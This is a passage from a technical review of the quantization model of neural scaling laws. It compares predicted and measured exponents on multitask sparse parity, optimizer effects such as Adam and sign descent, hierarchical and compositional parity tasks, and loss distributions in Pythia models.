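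Because its skill functions are fixed, the solvable model does not explain how a network discovers a parity. The best account of that is the gradient analysis by Barak and colleagues. They also observed delayed generalisation on small, fixed training sets, where the network fits the training examples long before it does well on new ones. The solvable model cannot reproduce this, because the same strength R_k determines its loss on both.

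The model also assumes that skills never interfere, but a network uses the same weights for many skills. Nam and colleagues suggest that the skills separate anyway, because the weights useful for common skills change much faster than those useful for rare ones. This is plausible for the five skills in their experiments, which have no relevant bits in common, but less convincing near rank 100, where dozens of skills would be improving at almost the same speed.

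Minniti and colleagues ran a larger test in 2026, with 64 independent parity tasks of two relevant bits each. The tasks drew these bits from a shared pool of 32, so each bit was relevant to four tasks on average. Another 32 bits were irrelevant to every task. The losses on individual tasks dropped sharply at different times, and the transition in the weighted average loss was 22.6 times as broad as that of the median task. Task frequencies fell as 1/rank, which corresponds to α = 0, so this experiment tests whether averaging smooths the loss but does not test the scaling exponents.

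More frequent tasks tended to be learned first, with a rank correlation of -0.80 between frequency and learning time (-1 would be a perfect ordering). The correlation was -0.77 and -0.71 in two repeats with new starting weights, and -0.71 and -0.63 when the researchers reassigned the frequencies among the tasks. Minniti and colleagues attribute the exceptions partly to some tasks being harder to optimise than others and partly to the bits that tasks share. In the solvable model, skills with equal starting strengths would emerge exactly in order of frequency.

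## How trained networks compare with the predicted exponents

Networks trained on multitask sparse parity follow power laws, but their exponents often differ from the predicted ones. Michaud and colleagues trained their networks with the Adam optimizer and varied the width of the hidden layer from 10 to 500 neurons and the size of the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples. They repeated the measurements for several values of α.

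| Exponent | Prediction | Measurement | Explanation offered by Michaud and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| α_N | α | Below α when α is small, above it when α is large | Size may affect optimisation as well as capacity |
| α_S | α/(α+1) | Always higher, e.g. about 0.45 instead of 0.29 at α = 0.4 | Networks learn rare subtasks sooner than expected |
| α_D | α/(α+1) | Much higher when α is small | Training stops before the network has learned every subtask it could |

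The measured exponent for training steps, 0.45, is much larger than predicted. Ten times as many steps cut the loss by 65%, compared with a predicted 48%. To find the cause, Michaud and colleagues recorded when the test loss on each subtask fell below 0.1 bits. This time scaled as p_k^-0.81, whereas the derivation assumes p_k^-1. At α = 0.4, the hundredth subtask would then take about 185 times as long to learn as the first, rather than the 630 times that the derivation implies.

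This explains only part of the gap. If learning time is proportional to p_k^-0.81, it grows with rank as k^(0.81 × 1.4), or k^1.13. Dividing 0.4 by 1.13 gives a predicted α_S of 0.35, still well below 0.45.

To measure the data exponent, Michaud and colleagues trained networks repeatedly on a fixed set of examples and recorded the lowest average test loss (early stopping). The networks learned some subtasks only after that point. When these are included, the number of subtasks learned, n, grew roughly as D^(1/(α+1)), as predicted. The assumption of a threshold number of examples therefore holds fairly well, and the discrepancy must come mostly from the step that converts n into loss.

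### The effect of a finite list

The derivation assumes infinitely many subtasks, but the experiment had 500. Once a network has learned the 100 most frequent, the loss it can still remove comes only from those ranked 101 to 500. The loss curve therefore bends downwards well before the network has learned every subtask.

The next table shows the size of this effect for α = 0.4. The figures are calculated from the definition of the task, not measured, and assume that the network learns each subtask completely and in strict order of frequency. The last two columns convert the slope for 500 subtasks into an exponent for steps, using each of the two relations between frequency and learning time.

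| Range of n | Slope of loss in n, infinite list | Slope of loss in n, 500 subtasks | α_S if time grows as p_k^-1 | α_S if time grows as p_k^-0.81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| 10 to 100 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| 1 to 100 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

Over the first hundred subtasks, the finite list and the measured learning times together give an α_S of 0.44, close to the 0.45 that Michaud and colleagues found. The agreement may be partly luck, because a different range of subtasks would give a different value. But the result shows that the high α_S need not contradict the basic mechanism.

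The finite list may also contribute to the high α_D. It matters most when α is small, because the frequencies then fall slowly and a larger share of an infinite list would lie beyond rank 500. Between ranks 10 and 100, the slope in n is 0.49 for α = 0.2 and 1.07 for α = 1. Since the finite list doesn't change how n grows, these slopes give an α_D of 0.41 for α = 0.2, far above the predicted 0.17, and 0.53 for α = 1, close to the predicted 0.50. The measurements show the same pattern, so early stopping may be only one of the causes.

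The parameter exponent is harder to explain. A finite list of subtasks should raise α_N above α, most of all when α is small, but the measured α_N is below α there. Some other effect must more than cancel the steepening. Rarer subtasks may take up more of the network, and Minniti and colleagues extend the derivation to this case. If the capacity that subtask k needs grows as k^δ, α_N becomes α/(1+δ). With δ = 0.5, an α of 0.3 would give an α_N of 0.2. No single positive δ can also explain why α_N exceeds α when α is large.

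Michaud and colleagues suspected that larger networks are also easier to train. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) give evidence for one way this can happen. They trained models of different widths on a mixture of regression tasks. In one test, they withheld a rare task for long periods, such as 1,280 steps, then presented it in a concentrated batch, keeping its overall frequency the same. Narrow models learned a little of the rare task from each batch and lost it as training on the common tasks resumed. Wide models kept what they had learned and built on it.

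A wide model has enough room to learn the common tasks almost completely, so their gradients become weak and stop overwriting what the model has learned about rare tasks. Huang and colleagues found less interference between tasks in larger language models too, in a series from 4 million to 4 billion parameters.

If narrow parity networks also forget rare subtasks, extra neurons would both add capacity and help the network use the capacity it already has. The number of learned subtasks would then grow faster than N, so α_N would exceed α. The effect should be strongest when α is large, since rare subtasks are then rarest, and this agrees with the 2023 measurements. Forgetting does not explain the low values of α_N at small α, and nobody has yet derived the measured α_N from this explanation.

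### How the optimizer changes the exponent for steps

The derivation of α_S assumes that a network learns a subtask at a rate proportional to the subtask's gradient, which is reasonable for plain gradient descent. Adam, however, divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients, so parameters with small gradients can move almost as fast as those with large ones.

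Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, first noticed that a network trained with Adam on two parities, one ten times rarer than the other, took only about twice as long to learn the rarer one. Its performance on the rarer parity began to improve rapidly just after it had finished learning the common one.

To explain this, they looked at sign gradient descent, a limiting case of Adam that moves every parameter by the same amount and uses the gradient only for the direction. Suppose a common skill contributes a gradient of +1 to some parameter and a rare skill contributes -0.1. Plain gradient descent adds them, so each skill influences the update in proportion to its gradient. In sign descent only the sign of the sum matters, and the common skill determines it for nearly every parameter. Once the network has learned the common skill, that skill's gradient vanishes.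 The rare skill then determines the signs, and the parameters take full-size steps towards learning it.

In the extreme case, skills wait in a queue and each takes the same time once its turn comes. Liu and colleagues call this the Domino model. The time to learn n skills is proportional to n, so n grows in proportion to S and the loss falls as S^-α. The predicted α_S is therefore α instead of α/(α+1). (Liu and colleagues use α for the Zipf exponent itself, so their α is α+1 here and their formula for α_S is α-1.)

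They derive the Domino model from a more general one, in which skills compete for a limited amount of progress. Let u_k be the part of skill k that the network has still to learn, falling from 1 to 0. Then

du_k/dt = -η·p_k·u_k / (p_1·u_1 + p_2·u_2 + … + w),

where η sets the overall speed and w stands for progress wasted on noise. Without w, the rates always add up to η, so a skill advances faster as others finish. The solution implies that, for a long list with power-law frequencies, the time to learn skill k is the sum of a term proportional to k and a term proportional to w/p_k. With no waste, learning time grows as k, as in the Domino model. With a lot of waste, it grows as 1/p_k, as in the quantization model. In simulations, w increased with the noise in the gradients and decreased with the batch size.

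Michaud and colleagues measured learning times that grew as k^1.13, between the k^1 predicted by the Domino model and the k^1.4 predicted by the original derivation. This fits the idea that Adam lies between sign descent and plain gradient descent.

Liu and colleagues also trained networks on the 2023 task with four settings of Adam that average past gradients over different lengths of time. They measured α_S between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. For the best-performing settings, both α_S and α_N tended to lie between α/(α+1) and α, although the quantization model predicts that α_N equals α regardless of the optimizer. Averaging squared gradients over fewer steps consistently lowered α_N, so the parameter exponent does not depend on capacity alone.

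However, queueing cannot fully explain the 2023 result, because at α = 0.4 the Domino model gives an α_S of at most 0.40, below the measured 0.45. A finite list would steepen the curve further, especially if the fit includes later steps.

Theoretical work also supports the view that the frequencies alone do not determine α_S. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) derives scaling laws for a memory task with power-law frequencies. With plain gradient descent, the loss can fall no faster than roughly S^-(α/(α+1)), the same exponent as in the quantization model. With Muon, an optimizer that evens out the size of each update across the directions of a weight matrix, the loss falls as about S^-2 for any α.

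### Closer agreement on a hierarchical task

Minniti and colleagues came much closer to the predicted parameter exponent using parities arranged in trees. Each node has its own parity of two bits. The answer at a root is this parity, and the answer at any other node is the NAND of its parity and the answer of the node above. A NAND is 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise 1. The network receives the bits and a label for the node, but not the tree.

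Each level has twice as many nodes as the one above, and the experimenters set α by choosing how much less often examples use each node than a node one level up. In one experiment, they trained networks with five hidden layers at ten widths from 8 to 512, on trees with 504 nodes in total. In the other, they trained one network of width 2,048 for each α, on trees with 4,088 nodes in total. They call this result a data exponent, but it corresponds to α_S because the batch size is fixed and no example repeats.

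| α | Measured α_N | Predicted α_S | Measured α_S | Earlier half of the fit | Later half of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.203 | 0.167 | 0.183 | 0.188 | 0.107 |
| 0.25 | 0.259 | 0.200 | 0.253 | 0.284 | 0.153 |
| 0.339 | 0.320 | 0.253 | 0.288 | 0.434 | 0.116 |

The parameter exponents differ from the prediction by 1.4% to 5.7%. One reason may be that these trees largely avoid the finite-list effect. The deepest level receives all the examples that would have gone to deeper levels, so the share of examples below any given level is the same as in an infinite tree. The 2023 task, by contrast, omits the tail of the distribution.

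Still, the evidence is limited. Minniti and colleagues used one random seed. At the largest α, some networks temporarily forgot tasks late in training, so the researchers took the loss from an earlier checkpoint for three of the ten widths, a rule they call exploratory.

The exponents for steps are 10% to 27% too high, and they were also too high in 2023. They also depend strongly on which part of the curve is fitted. At α = 0.339, the slope falls from 0.434 in the earlier half to 0.116 in the later half, so the overall value of 0.288 describes neither half, and the curve is weak evidence for any particular exponent.

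### When subtasks depend on each other

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) uses a version called compositional multitask sparse parity, in which the subtasks are not independent. More than one control bit can be on at once, and the answer is then the parity of all the relevant bits of the chosen subtasks. No two subtasks share a relevant bit.

One experiment had four simple subtasks with four relevant bits each, and one composite subtask that required the parity of all sixteen bits. When networks with two hidden layers trained on equal numbers of examples of all five subtasks, 27 out of 40 learned the composite subtask within 2 billion examples, and most of these needed fewer than 200 million. When the networks trained only on the composite subtask, none of the 40 learned it within 2 billion examples, even though they were given five times as many examples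 of it.

Under the quantization model, making a subtask five times as frequent should make learning it five times faster. Here the increase prevented learning because it came from removing the simpler subtasks. A network that already computes the four simple parities only needs the parity of those four results, which is far easier than finding sixteen relevant bits at once. Depth helped, which is consistent with this explanation. With a single hidden layer, 19 of the 40 networks learned the composite subtask, and they took much longer. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark caution that the task is "fairly contrived" and that effects this strong may be uncommon in practice.

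Frequency still matters when subtasks depend on each other. Minniti and colleagues varied how often the network saw the lower nodes relative to the upper ones in a two-level version of their trees. When the lower nodes were only 1.1 times as frequent, the network learned a lower node before the one above it in none of 96 cases. When they were five times as frequent, it did so in 73 of the 96. The network had apparently learned to compute the lower node's answer without building on the upper one. Minniti and colleagues therefore model learning time as proportional to a skill's difficulty divided by its frequency, where the difficulty depends on what the network can already do.

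Dependence also changes how much each skill reduces the loss. In another experiment, each of 32 tasks was the NAND of two parities, one private to the task and one shared by eight tasks. The answer is 1 in three quarters of examples, so a network that can compute neither parity can still reach a loss of 0.81 bits by predicting 1 with probability 3/4. If the network can compute one of the parities, its loss can fall to zero on the half of examples where that parity is 0, because the answer must be 1. In the other half, the answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average loss is 0.5 bits.

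Minniti and colleagues observed this pause in one task of a single training run. The network had largely learned the private parity by step 750, and its loss then stayed near half a bit for thousands of steps. The network first answered every test example correctly at step 11,400. The loss fell in two stages, by 0.31 and then 0.5 bits. Which parity reduces the loss more depends on which is learned first, so neither has the fixed value that the original derivation assigns to each quantum.

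### Comparison with language models

If language models consist of quanta at all, they look more like these dependent versions of the task than like the original. Michaud and colleagues examined the losses of Pythia models on about 10 million tokens and found no second peak like the one that unlearned subtasks produce at 1 bit. Losses near zero were the most common, but most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of around 5 to 10 bits. The loss on most tokens also improved at several model sizes, which could mean that these predictions are polygenic or that learning is gradual. The frequencies of the supposed quanta are inconclusive because the method for measuring them is imprecise. From the scaling of the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues expected the sizes of their gradient clusters to fall with a slope of -1.08, and they measured about -1.24. They considered this within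 the margin of error. On multitask sparse parity, the method's error was about 0.3, almost twice the difference on text.
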